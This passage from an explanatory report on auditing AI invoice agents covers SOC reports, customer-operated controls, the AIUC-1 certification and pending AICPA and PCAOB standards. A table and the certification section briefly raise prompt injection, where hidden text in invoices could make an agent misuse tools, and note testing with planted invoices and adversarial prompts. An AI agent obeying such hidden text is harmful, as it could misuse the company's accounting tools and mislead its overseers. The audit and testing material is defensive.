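A SOC 1 report covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers one or more of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. KPMG considers SOC 1 reports the more common source of evidence about financial controls, although SOC 2 reports may provide evidence about some general controls.

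Both kinds of report come in two types. A type 1 report describes the supplier's controls and assesses their design on one date. A type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period and gives the results, so a customer who needs evidence of operating effectiveness can't rely on a type 1 report alone.

Even a type 2 report may end before the customer's year-end. If it covers the 12 months to September 30, it misses the last quarter, when the invoice agent was using its new model. The auditor should ask management about changes at the supplier after the report period, and get more evidence if the gap is long or the service is important.

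The auditor should also ask about the reputation, competence and independence of the firm that signed the report. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that firms often sign reports within days or weeks. The customer's auditor can't pass responsibility to such a firm, or even refer to its report in the opinion on internal control.

### The controls the customer has to operate

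A SOC report may state that the supplier's controls achieve their objectives only if customers operate certain controls of their own. Auditors call these complementary user entity controls. For the invoice agent, they might include:

- giving the agent only the permissions it needs;
- replacing API keys when someone who could have copied them leaves;
- testing a new model version before using it;
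- comparing the agent's postings with the original invoices.

KPMG expects these controls, performed by people, to become more important as suppliers build AI into their services. The auditor has to check that the company operates them. All three findings about the invoice agent are the customer's failures, so they could occur even if the supplier had a perfect report.

The following table shows what a typical SOC report would establish about a supplier of agents:

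| Question | Would the report answer it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier's staff read the company's invoices? | Usually, if it covers security or confidentiality | The contract and the supplier's access logs |
| Does the supplier approve changes to its own software? | Usually | The supplier's change notices |
| Does the developer of the underlying model have good controls? | Only if the report includes that developer | The developer's own SOC report |
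| Does the agent read this company's invoices correctly? | No | A sample for each release |
| Can hidden text make it misuse this company's tools? | No | Planted test invoices |
| Can it edit bank details? | No, because the company grants that permission | The accounting system |

A report on processing integrity might show that the supplier's platform delivered the model's answer complete and unaltered, but the answer could still be wrong. KPMG warns that customers may have limited ability to rely on a supplier's controls to ensure that AI results are reliable. It recommends matching each risk to a control objective in the report and checking whether the objectives mention agents or only the wider accounting system.

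AS 2201 also allows the auditor to test the company's own controls over the supplier's work, such as reprocessing selected items or comparing output with source documents. For the invoice agent, these tests provide better evidence than any SOC report because they use the company's invoices and permissions.

### Certificates for agents

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), tries to fill part of this gap. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 assessments, an independent auditor reviews an agent's code, configuration and logs, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the standard covers risks that existing certifications do not, such as prompt injection and unauthorized actions, but cautions that a new certification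 has to earn credibility through scrutiny.

These tests are more relevant to an agent's behavior than a general review of its vendor's governance. But AIUC launched the standard, accredits the assessors and runs the technical tests, so an auditor should ask how independent the result is. A certificate for a vendor's product also wouldn't show how the agent behaves when a customer gives it six tools and the customer's own supplier records. KPMG warns that AI certificates generally don't address the process and IT risks that matter for financial reporting.

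### What the AICPA and the PCAOB require

Neither body appears to have a requirement in force specifically for agents in audited processes. Existing standards still apply, so an auditor of a US public company has to assess an agent under AS 2201 like any other part of the process.

The PCAOB has so far issued a 2026 request for comment on updating auditing standards for AI, according to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, an article from the California accountants' society. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the AICPA's board was considering guidance on the use of technology such as AI.

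The AICPA is further along with SOC 2. The public can comment on its draft criteria until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to how suppliers describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). KPMG expects the new criteria to include new or enhanced considerations for AI (*The future of SOC reporting*). Until the AICPA adopts them, a supplier's SOC 2 report may meet the current criteria but contain little about the supplier's agents.

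The AICPA has also partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks involved. No auditing standard requires a supplier to have it, and COSO's guidance on generative AI is voluntary too.

The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US audit firms and is not a regulator, advises companies to look for "invisible AI" built into their accounting systems. The auditor can then ask each vendor which AI features it has added since its last SOC report, whether they are on by default, and which can change or approve a transaction.
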